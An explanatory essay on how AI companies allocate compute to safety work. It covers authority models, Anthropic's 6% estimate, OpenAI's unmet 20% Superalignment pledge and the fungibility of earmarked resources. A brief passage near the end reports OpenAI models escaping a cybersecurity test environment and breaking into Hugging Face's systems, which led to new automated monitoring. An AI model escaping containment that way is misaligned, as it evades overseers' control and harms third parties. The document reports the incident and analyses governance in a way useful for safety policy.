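# Can safety staff steer an AI company's resources when its leadership does not share their priorities?

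## Who controls an AI company's resources, and how much goes to safety

Companies that build advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people whose main concern is preventing serious harm from those systems. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, some study how to make models do what their developers intend, and others build tools to monitor models in use. The term "safety staff" covers all of them, whatever their job titles. Their work requires resources that the rest of the company also wants, and leadership, meaning the executives who set budgets, approve hiring and choose release dates, decides who gets them. This is an ordinary division of labour when the two groups want the same things, but it becomes a problem when leadership would rather use the next thousand chips to build a stronger model or serve customers than for safety work.

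Safety teams need compute, which is computing power, mostly AI chips and time on them. Companies use it to train, study and run models. Safety teams also need permission to hire and access to unreleased models, because a test on last year's model reveals little about the next one. They need time to test a finished model before it goes on sale, because a test that finishes after the launch cannot delay it. Money pays for all of this, and some of the relevant money is held outside the company, in foundations and in shares that employees have pledged to charity.

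Compute is often the scarcest of these resources. Chips and data centres take a long time to order and build, so a company's supply is roughly fixed in the short run, and every hour of chip time could go to other work with a visible return. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had better models than GPT-5, then its newest, but lacked the capacity to offer them, according to Fortune (2025). The company's president described a "compute scarce" world to taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Both men had a reason to stress the shortage, since OpenAI was planning enormous spending on data centres. Still, holding back models it could sell is a fairly clear sign that the company was short of chips.

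AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, have tightened the competition. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported these figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described a similar change among its researchers and pointed out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. If so, compute begins to substitute for hiring, and a safety team with many staff but few chips would be short of labour as well as experiments.

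### Formal and real authority

An earmark is a resource set aside for a stated purpose, in this case safety. A promise, a contract, a law or the terms of a gift can create one. Whether an earmark changes anything depends on who controls the resource after the announcement. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When a chief executive signs whatever a division head proposes, the division head has real authority even though the chief executive has formal authority.

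Their model has a principal (the boss), an agent (the subordinate) and several possible projects, of which they can carry out one or none. At the outset neither party knows what any project is worth, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blind. Each party can spend effort on finding out. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing; the agent does the same with probability e. An informed principal picks the project that suits the principal best, which is worth B. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends a personal favourite, worth b to the agent, from which the principal can expect αB. The number α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it measures congruence: how far the agent's favourite also serves the principal. A matching number β does the same job in the other direction. Writing g_P and g_A for the costs of effort, the expected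 payoffs are:

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

Agent: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

The subordinate prevails when the subordinate is informed and the boss is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that the boss is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. In this case, the boss does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because rejecting it yields nothing and choosing another option without information risks a very bad outcome.

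The same payoffs determine when a boss will investigate. A small increase in the boss's effort, E, is worth (1 − αe)·B per unit to the boss, before the cost of the effort. Suppose the subordinate is informed 80% of the time (e = 0.8). The gain is 0.28B when congruence (α) is 0.9 and 0.84B, three times as much, when it is 0.2. Bosses therefore have little reason to check on subordinates whose aims they share, but they will check on the others and then decide for themselves. Extra effort by the subordinate brings the subordinate (1 − E)·b per unit, so one who expects the boss to step in has less reason to investigate.

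Safety staff look like good candidates for this kind of real authority because they know much better than executives which tests an AI model needs and what a worrying result means. But a compute budget differs from Aghion and Tirole's model in a way that hurts safety staff. Turning a proposal down yields zero in their model, whereas in an AI company it frees the chips for a training run or for customers, and leadership has a fair idea of what those are worth. If the next-best use of the chips is worth r, an uninformed executive should approve the safety proposal only if αB, the benefit leadership expects from it, is greater than r. This is a stricter condition than Aghion and Tirole's, which required only that leadership and staff want some of the same things. It gets harder to meet with every customer the company cannot serve, because each one raises r.

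Aghion and Tirole also considered giving formal authority to the agent, who then makes the decision and whom the principal cannot overrule. One of their cases is an employee with an irrevocable contractual right to make a particular decision. The principal loses control but gains an agent with more initiative. An earmark for safety looks like such a transfer, and it would increase initiative, because few researchers will spend months designing an experiment that needs ten thousand chips if they doubt they will get them. But if leadership can withdraw or reinterpret the earmark, it still has formal authority, and the staff have real authority over the reserved chips only until leadership wants them back.

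Most safety researchers also do not attend the meetings where budgets are set. They rely on a sponsor, a senior person who argues there for the team's budget and passes on what the team knows. If leaders trust the sponsor, the sponsor may persuade them that the team's aims are closer to their own than they had thought. The team's influence therefore depends a good deal on its sponsor, and the team can lose that influence if the sponsor resigns or falls out of favour, even when the rules stay the same.

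### Three kinds of misaligned leadership

An AI company's leaders can depart from safety staff's priorities because they are rushed, indifferent or opposed to safety work. Staff's chances of steering resources differ in each case.

A rushed leadership agrees with safety staff about the danger but presses on, usually because a competitor is close behind. Congruence is fairly high here, and the problems are r and the lack of time. Aghion and Tirole listed urgency and overload among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, since a busy boss has no time to investigate. Staff who bring a finished and costed proposal may therefore get it approved almost unread. They will find it much harder to win a delay, because leadership thinks it is short of time. Some public statements are consistent with executives taking the risk seriously but not wanting to slow down alone. In September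 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

An indifferent leadership neither opposes safety work nor takes much interest in it. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a boss who deals with the same subordinates repeatedly can build a reputation for intervening only in matters the boss considers important. Safety staff under such a boss may have considerable freedom over which questions they study and what they publish. That freedom ends when they request enough resources to displace something leadership does care about, though until then it is easy to mistake for support. A sponsor probably matters most under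 this kind of leadership, since nobody else involved in the decision has a reason to raise safety work.

Executives may also oppose safety work, because they believe that it slows the company for no good reason or that written findings of danger will end up in a lawsuit. Aghion and Tirole's model excludes this case by assuming that each party's favourite project always brings the other some benefit. Without that assumption, α can be zero or negative, and an uninformed boss rejects whatever the staff propose. Expertise no longer helps the staff, since it only makes them better at something leadership does not want. Aghion and Tirole also found that when aims clash badly and the boss has formal authority, the subordinate may pass on less information, for fear of how the boss will use it. Staff in this position need somebody else with formal authority, such as a board, a court, a regulator or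 a donor, or some way to make leadership worse off for refusing.

It is hard for safety staff to tell whether an executive refused a request out of haste, indifference or hostility. Leaders' sacrifices are better evidence of their priorities than their public expressions of concern, which are easy to make. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in the summer of 2026. Because the company gave up something it valued, the pause is stronger evidence than an essay, though it does not show that the next request from a safety team will succeed. Leaders may also differ from one another. A head of research may be rushed while a head of product is indifferent, and a safety team's success can depend on which of them controls the chips it needs.

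### How a company divides its compute

Most public information about how AI companies allocate chips concerns OpenAI and dates from 2024, so the details may have changed. A company first divides its chips between serving customers, developing new models and everything else, so the chips used for customers are already committed when research teams make their case. Research teams then receive budgets for a fixed period. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with OpenAI's safety work, reported that the company set these budgets quarterly.

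Because projects do not follow a quarterly schedule, OpenAI also let researchers ask between budget meetings for "flex" compute, their term for capacity beyond what the budget gave them. This matters a good deal for safety work, some of which nobody can plan. If a model does something alarming in the second week of a quarter, the team that wants to find out why has to request flex compute or wait for the next budget meeting.

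People above the team decide whether to approve requests at both stages. Quartz, relaying press reports, wrote that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down requests for chips from its Superalignment team, to which the company had publicly promised 20% of its computing power. Despite that promise, the team still had to ask for chips, and leadership could refuse.

Such a process works against safety staff in two ways, even where nobody means them harm. First, because the budget lapses every three months, a four-year commitment must survive sixteen rounds of bargaining, against rivals whose case may grow stronger each time. Second, the team gets no chips for the next quarter unless executives approve them. Aghion and Tirole observed that subordinates gain real authority when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. That protects a team that already has its chips and can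 keep using them, but not one that needs new approval each quarter. If several executives have to agree before that team can have more, each additional one is another person who might refuse.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Few figures are available on how the bargaining turns out. The best current one is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026), which estimated that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also reported the figure. Anthropic proposed three measurements for following AI development inside the leading companies: how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. It chose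 compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a passage quoted by Wheatley.

Anthropic tallied actual compute use over that one week and calculated safety research's share of the compute that went into AI research and development, which is less than all the compute the company runs. It defined safety research narrowly. According to IT之家, it excluded work that improves a model's abilities and safety together, as well as the separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons. The company also gave a second figure of about 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it means. IT之家 took it as the safety share of the research and development that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes took it as the share of all research and development compute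 used by such AI-driven work, which would not be a safety share.

A safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety work, and it means very little until somebody names the total. An invented company shows how much the choice matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, drew up a sample disclosure in which serving customers takes 19% of all compute, safeguard classifiers 4%, research on capabilities 64% and other research, such as safety, 4%, while 7% of the chips stand idle. Treat all the other research as safety research, and the company could truthfully report any of these shares:

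| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research compute | about 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | about 11% |

The figures in the table are made up, so the second row's resemblance to Anthropic's number confirms nothing. But the same arithmetic applies to Anthropic. The same safety research would be less than 6% of all its compute, and including the classifiers would raise that share.

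The line around safety research is just as open to argument. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would hold up even if companies reframed their work to suit it. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and preferred to err by counting too much as capabilities work. To its credit, Anthropic leans the same way when it classifies mixed work, since a company that wanted to look generous would have counted it as safety work.

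The 6% figure covers only one week, and the safety share in any week depends on what else is running. A large training run lowers the share even if safety researchers keep all their chips, and the share rises when other work shrinks. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to shift if the leading companies coordinated a slowdown. Anthropic also decided for itself which work to count as safety. It describes the measurements as prototypes and said in September that it planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor them.

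The company also argued, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% share does not directly represent its whole effort on safety. That is a fair point about past research, because good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments on modest hardware. The argument will be weaker if AI agents come to do much of the research, because the amount of safety research will then depend more directly on compute. The published figure also leaves open whether the safety teams got the compute they asked for. Leadership may have met every request or refused half of them.

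Comparison with other companies is hardly possible because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published a comparable safety share. OpenAI's nearest counterpart to Anthropic's report came out eleven days earlier and covers how its researchers use coding agents, how much code they write and how many experiments they run. The 20% that Constantin reported is the extra compute OpenAI's safety monitoring requires when models are used, not a share of research. Even if other companies published safety shares, the figures would not be comparable without a common method. This is one reason Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to file regular reports that outside auditors check.

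Epoch AI, an outside research group, estimates how much total compute five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) use for research, training and inference, which means running finished models. These totals could help convert a safety share from a percentage into a number of chips. For Anthropic, this would also require knowing what fraction of its compute goes to research and development, and for the other four, it would require knowing the safety share itself.

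## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, and what became of it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new research team set up to study how people could keep control of a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than they are. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem and gave itself the same four years to solve it. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend).

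The plan required a lot of computing power. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Before anyone could trust such a system, the team had to learn how AI models could help people judge the work of other models, and how to automate the search for bad behaviour. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and check that its tests caught them. This work involves repeatedly training and running models, preferably ones close to the company's best.

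OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. The promised computing power would have been a strong attraction for them, and some who joined probably relied on the promise when they chose the job.

### The refused requests

Less than a year later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received the promised compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team's quarterly budgets came to far less than 20% and that executives routinely refused it additional "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one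 source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever had been the team's sponsor. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had even more trouble getting compute after November. Sources told Kahn that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its chips.

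One source disagreed and said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's fall cannot explain the whole shortage. The team would have lacked chips from the summer of 2023, even while its leader was a cofounder with a seat on the board, and it is hard to think of a better-placed sponsor. If the shortage instead began only when Sutskever went, the team's weakness was its dependence on one person. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a problem that grew worse in November must already have existed in some form.

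Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's formal departure. On 17 May 2024 he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Superalignment had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

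Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. People close to a disappointed team may have remembered the refusals better than the approvals, and Kahn published no internal budget to check their accounts against. But all of them agreed that the team never came near 20%, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions and does not appear to have since published a figure that contradicts the sources.

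In 2026, The New Yorker published a more precise figure in an investigation based partly on internal documents. According to Tech Brew, it reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, and on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew did not specify the total. Newer AI chips do much more work per hour, so a share counted in chips would overstate the computing power of a team given old ones. The figure fits Kahn's account, but it is not necessarily independent confirmation, because some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

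### OpenAI's replies

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and describing their own approach. According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. Leadership may therefore have refused Superalignment's requests because it thought the team was doing the less useful kind of safety research, not because it was indifferent to safety. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, two parties can have low congruence even when both believe they are working on safety.

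The company also began to describe safety as everybody's work. On 21 May 2024, the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its work on safety "has always happened across OpenAI". Two months later, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators had left out the words "secured to date", so they were asking about a far larger promise than OpenAI had made.

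Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He added that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated the point the next day in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, referring to "at least 20%" for safety efforts "across the entire company". Kwon answered yes to the senators' question but gave no percentage, which they had requested only if the answer was no.

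OpenAI was partly right about its own announcement. In July 2023 it had called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but had also written that "we expect many teams to contribute", so the compute was never for Sutskever and Leike's team alone. However, the company had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety. It had described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and limiting misuse and bias. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its promise with what it was already doing. Altman later told the New Yorker, as quoted by Tech Brew, that the company would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which suggests an even looser definition of what counts.

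### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The differences are large, and they grow because the promise was tied to OpenAI's July 2023 compute while its supply kept expanding.

Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and that its total triples every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of OpenAI's fleet. A fifth of the July 2023 capacity is 20 units. If safety researchers hold those 20 units throughout, they have 20% of the company's compute in the first year but only 20/2,700, or 0.7%, in the fourth. The same calculation for each schedule gives:

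| Schedule, as a share of July 2023 capacity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% in every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The columns show the share of the company's compute in that year. Many people assumed that OpenAI had promised a fifth of everything it would own, which would be 20% in every column. Over four years that comes to 800 unit-years of compute, compared with 80 if researchers keep the original 20 units throughout and 20 if they get 5 units a year. The largest amount is forty times the smallest, and a reader could take any of the three from a headline about 20%. Slower growth narrows the gap but does not close it. If the total only doubled each year, a fixed fifth of July 2023 capacity would still shrink to 2.5% of the company's compute by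 the fourth year.

Superalignment wanted to study the most capable models, and developers use more compute on those as their supply grows. A fixed number of chips could run the same experiments in 2027 as in 2023, but a reserve that could support work on a leading model in the first year might be enough only for much smaller models by the fourth. The earmark was therefore most useful at the start, when leadership was turning down the team's requests.

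It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise. Superalignment existed only during the first of the four years, so only the first column applies. If the New Yorker's 1% to 2% refers to July 2023 capacity, the team got far too little for a schedule of 20% or even 5% a year, but enough for a schedule that leaves most of the compute to the end. If it refers to the company's total at the time, the team could have had more. With compute tripling annually, the total would have grown about two and a half times by May 2024, and 2% of it would equal 5% of the July 2023 capacity. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had close to 20% of that capacity, but a company following the 5% schedule would not have given it that much either.

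OpenAI could defend a late schedule on scientific grounds, since its plan called for using the most compute once an automated researcher existed. But nobody appears to have told the team about such a schedule, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before the large allocation would have arrived.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep its promise. On the tripling assumption, it could deliver all of the smallest version, 20 units for one year, by using 0.7% of its compute in the final year. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research and development compute suggests that OpenAI may well already use more than that on alignment. OpenAI could therefore meet the literal terms of its promise without taking any compute from other work.

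### Which gaps mattered

OpenAI's pledge did not give a total amount of computing power, set a schedule, or name a recipient with the right to use the chips. It also had no public accounting and no one to enforce it. The evidence of harm is much stronger for some of these omissions than for others.

The team's lack of a right to use the chips did the most visible damage, because it left the decision to executives with competing uses for them. If Leike had been able to use reserved capacity without McGrew's approval, the team could have continued its experiments even after losing Sutskever as an advocate. Because the promise named no recipient, OpenAI could also answer critics more easily by saying that the computing power was meant for the whole company. A team with a right to the chips could hand back hours it did not need, which would address the reasonable objection that 25 people may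 not be able to make good use of a fifth of a company's chips. Kahn's sources also complained of refused requests, not idle capacity.

The promise had no schedule, which weakened the team in each of those negotiations. Without a quarterly minimum, no single refusal broke the promise, since leadership could still intend to make up the difference later. Staff could not show that it had been broken until the July 2027 deadline, by which time most of them would have left or moved to other work.

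OpenAI promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" but never said how much compute that was. The phrase might cover only the chips it was running in July 2023 or also those it had on order, which could be a much larger amount because the company was expanding fast. The ambiguity probably mattered less inside OpenAI, where the team received so much less than 20% that a more exact total would hardly have changed its complaint, but it caused lasting confusion outside. The senators misstated the promise in 2024, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* still described it in July 2026 as a pledge of 20% of the company's compute.

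Because OpenAI published no accounts, nobody outside the company can say, more than three years later, how much of the 20% it has delivered. When Kwon told the senators that OpenAI was upholding the commitment, they had no figures to check this against. The effect of having no enforcer is harder to assess, because nobody seems to have tried to enforce the pledge apart from the senators, whose letter asked questions but imposed no penalty. The wording would also have made enforcement difficult, since an enforcer would first have had to decide which of the schedules OpenAI had promised.

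### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI folded the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation and, in late May 2024, announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the board (Fortune, 2024). In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the case for the merger seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI later said that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together.

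Many of the people concerned did not stay to see how this worked. By August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, who spoke to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. That is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. In October 2024 the AGI Readiness team came to an end when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a single system as capable as a person.)

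OpenAI had a team named Mission Alignment from September 2024 to February 2026. Data Phoenix quoted the company's description of it as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. Such a team needs little computing power and could not have taken over Superalignment's research, so The Next Web's description of it as Superalignment's successor seems generous. When OpenAI disbanded the team, its members moved to other posts and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

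In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

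Both may be right, and the merger could either help or hurt safety work's access to compute. Glaese is better placed to get chips for safety work than an outsider petitioning the research department. But she also has other research to support, and if she decides against a safety project, the disagreement may never reach anyone above her. A merged department also makes it harder to work out how much compute goes to safety, the figure needed to test Altman's claim of at least 20% across the company.

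At about the same time, OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, among senior staff by subject. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed that report and also reported OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The team's previous leader, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic only in February, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

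Splitting up a central team has some advantages. The Next Web pointed out that people can file warnings with a separate risk team and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may be heard sooner. But after a split, no single team has an overall view of the danger or submits a single budget request to cover it.

OpenAI's senior staff also kept changing. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed her departure alongside those of Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been at the company less than a year. Each could have had personal reasons for leaving. But researchers who depend on a sponsor for chips have to start again whenever that sponsor is replaced, and OpenAI's safety staff have had to do so often since 2024.

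The 20% overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring differs from the promised 20% because it is a share of only the inference compute being monitored. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) by requiring automated monitoring whenever it trains its stronger models by reinforcement learning (trial and error) or evaluates them with access to tools.

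This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the 2023 pledge. The amount of compute rises with a defined activity, and a safety team need not request chips each quarter, because researchers are not supposed to do the work without the monitoring. The commitment is also much smaller than 20% of the company's compute. The overhead would be 6% of the total if monitored inference made up 30% of it, and 1% if monitored inference made up 5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose the proportion. Monitoring catches bad behaviour in today's models, but it does not serve Superalignment's purpose, which was to work out how to align much stronger ones.

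Alignment researchers did benefit from the same changes. OpenAI had paused many research jobs until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and it decided to move safety and alignment work first. This let those researchers resume paused work before their colleagues, although OpenAI did not say how much compute they received.

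## How money or compute set aside for safety gets diverted

OpenAI's safety staff struggled to get the chips they had been promised. Even when a company delivers everything it set aside for safety, leadership can cut what it was already spending on safety, so that the total barely changes. Economists call this fungibility, and compute is easy to substitute in this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that its compute is "a single, fungible pool".

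### A worked example

If a company has 1,000 units of compute and its leadership would choose to spend 60 of them on safety, a rule requiring at least 50 changes nothing. A minimum of 200 would add 140 units if leadership complied, but those units would come out of training and serving customers, so leadership would have a strong reason to evade the rule.

Now suppose there is no rule, and a donor gives the company 50 units to use only for safety. The company has 1,050 units, and leadership still wants to spend 6% of the total on safety, which is 63. It uses the donor's 50 as agreed, adds 13 of its own, and moves the other 47 it would have spent on safety to different work. Safety gains only 3 units, and the donor could trace all 50 donated units to real safety experiments without noticing that the company had moved its own.

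A large gift is harder to offset. If the donor gives 200 units, leadership would like safety to have only 72 in total, but it cannot use the donor's units for anything else. Even if it cuts its own contribution to zero, safety still has 200.

| Case | Leadership's own units for safety | Donated units | Total for safety | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule or gift | 60 | 0 | 60 | – |
| Minimum of 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
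| Minimum of 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 140 |
| Gift of 50 | 13 | 50 | 63 | 3 |
| Gift of 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 140 |

The effect of a gift changes at about 64 units, where the gift alone makes up 6% of the enlarged total. Each unit donated up to that point adds only 0.06 of a unit to safety work, and each unit beyond it adds a full unit.

All this assumes that leadership can treat a small gift exactly like its own compute. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, relaxed that assumption. They wrote φ for the fraction of a gift that the recipient can treat as ordinary income, and β for the share of any extra ordinary income that it would spend on the donor's purpose. As long as the recipient still spends something of its own on that purpose, each donated unit adds:

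(1 − φ) + φ·β

In the example, β is 0.06. If φ is 1, a gift of 50 adds 3 units, as before. If φ is 0, it adds all 50, and if φ is 0.5, it adds 26.5. The value of a small earmark therefore depends mostly on φ, which researchers can estimate only by watching what recipients do.

### What happened to earmarked money

American state lotteries provide a good test of earmarking, because some states reserve the profits for schools and others do not. *Does Earmarking Matter?* (Novarro 2002) found that a dollar earmarked for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar without an earmark, and by 60 cents more than a dollar earmarked for something else. Standard theory predicts no difference, because states spend far more on education than their lotteries earn, so a legislature can offset every earmarked dollar by cutting the rest of the school budget.

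*The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) found a similar result. Of the 38 states with lotteries, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. In those states, 50 to 70 cents of each dollar of profit reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents where profits went into the state's general fund. Earmarking therefore added 20 to 40 cents per dollar, but 30 to 50 cents still went elsewhere. States that choose to earmark may already care more about schools, which could make earmarking look more effective than it is.

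The evidence from foreign aid is more mixed. Feyzioglu and his coauthors studied cheap loans that donors made to 14 developing countries for particular sectors between 1971 and 1990. A dollar lent for transport and communications raised government spending on that sector by 92 cents, and a dollar lent for energy raised energy spending by 36 cents. A dollar lent for agriculture had no detectable effect on agricultural spending. The estimates of φ were 0.09, 0.65 and 1.08, respectively. In the imaginary AI company, a gift of 50 units would add about 46 units to safety with the transport estimate of φ, 19 with the energy estimate, and 3 if φ were 1.

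The transport result held up when Feyzioglu and colleagues changed their method, but the energy and agriculture results were less stable, and the estimates for education and health were often too imprecise to be useful. The choice of countries also mattered. A dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents in the 14 countries but by only 33 cents in a larger sample of 38.

Such estimates can also overstate diversion if they include aid that donors spend themselves, which never appears in the recipient government's accounts. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated on-budget from off-budget aid for education and health and found that off-budget aid displaced little of the government's own spending. *The impact of aid on total government expenditures*, a later study with a larger sample, likewise found diversion only in on-budget aid. This suggests that an AI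 company's leadership may find it harder to offset safety compute held outside the company's own pool.

### Why money sometimes sticks

In the late 1960s, economists compared how local government spending changes when residents grow richer and when the government receives a grant. An extra dollar of private income raised spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a full dollar. This became known as the flypaper effect after the economist Arthur Okun remarked that money seems to stick where it hits (Inman 2008, *The Flypaper Effect*). An earlier review, also titled *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler 1995), contrasted estimates that governments spend nearly 100% of a grant with the 5% to 10% that theory predicts for most American states. It also described similar behaviour in firms, which is relevant to AI companies because nearly all the other evidence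 comes from governments.

The best studies use changes in funding that the recipients could not influence, and even their results conflict. Inman describes one in which American school districts spent all of an increase in federal aid in the first year, but had returned most of it to local taxpayers after three years. Swedish municipalities spent all of an increase in funding and did not cut taxes. The case most relevant to AI safety is how American states used money from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry. They spent about 20 cents of each dollar on tobacco control, although extra income from other sources had almost no effect on that spending. Company leaders who are indifferent to safety might likewise spend some of a gift meant for safety on safety, even if they would have spent hardly any of the company's own money that way.

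Matching rules are one reason money gets spent on its intended purpose. If a donor pays half the cost of each additional project, the recipient loses the donor's half whenever it cuts its own. Feyzioglu and his coauthors suggested that matching requirements helped explain the transport result. They also pointed out that a road or a port is a large, indivisible project, so a government cannot easily trim its own contribution. For the same reason, funding for a safety experiment that needs ten thousand chips at once might be harder to trim than a general research budget.

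Another explanation is that people keep separate mental accounts for different sorts of money and do not move money between them. Inman thought the evidence ruled out a strict version of this, partly because large school districts in New York spent their whole grants while small ones treated grants much like other income. He preferred a political explanation, in which voters cannot bind officials in advance on every spending decision, so officials who receive a grant can keep much of it for the programmes they run, especially in large governments.

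A safety team might hold on to a grant in the same way if it had its own budget and a sponsor willing to fight for it. But an AI company's executives can reassign chips at the next quarterly review, while a legislature needs a majority to move money. A grant is therefore probably more likely to be diverted in an AI company than in an American state, and this may happen faster than the three years it took in the school districts.

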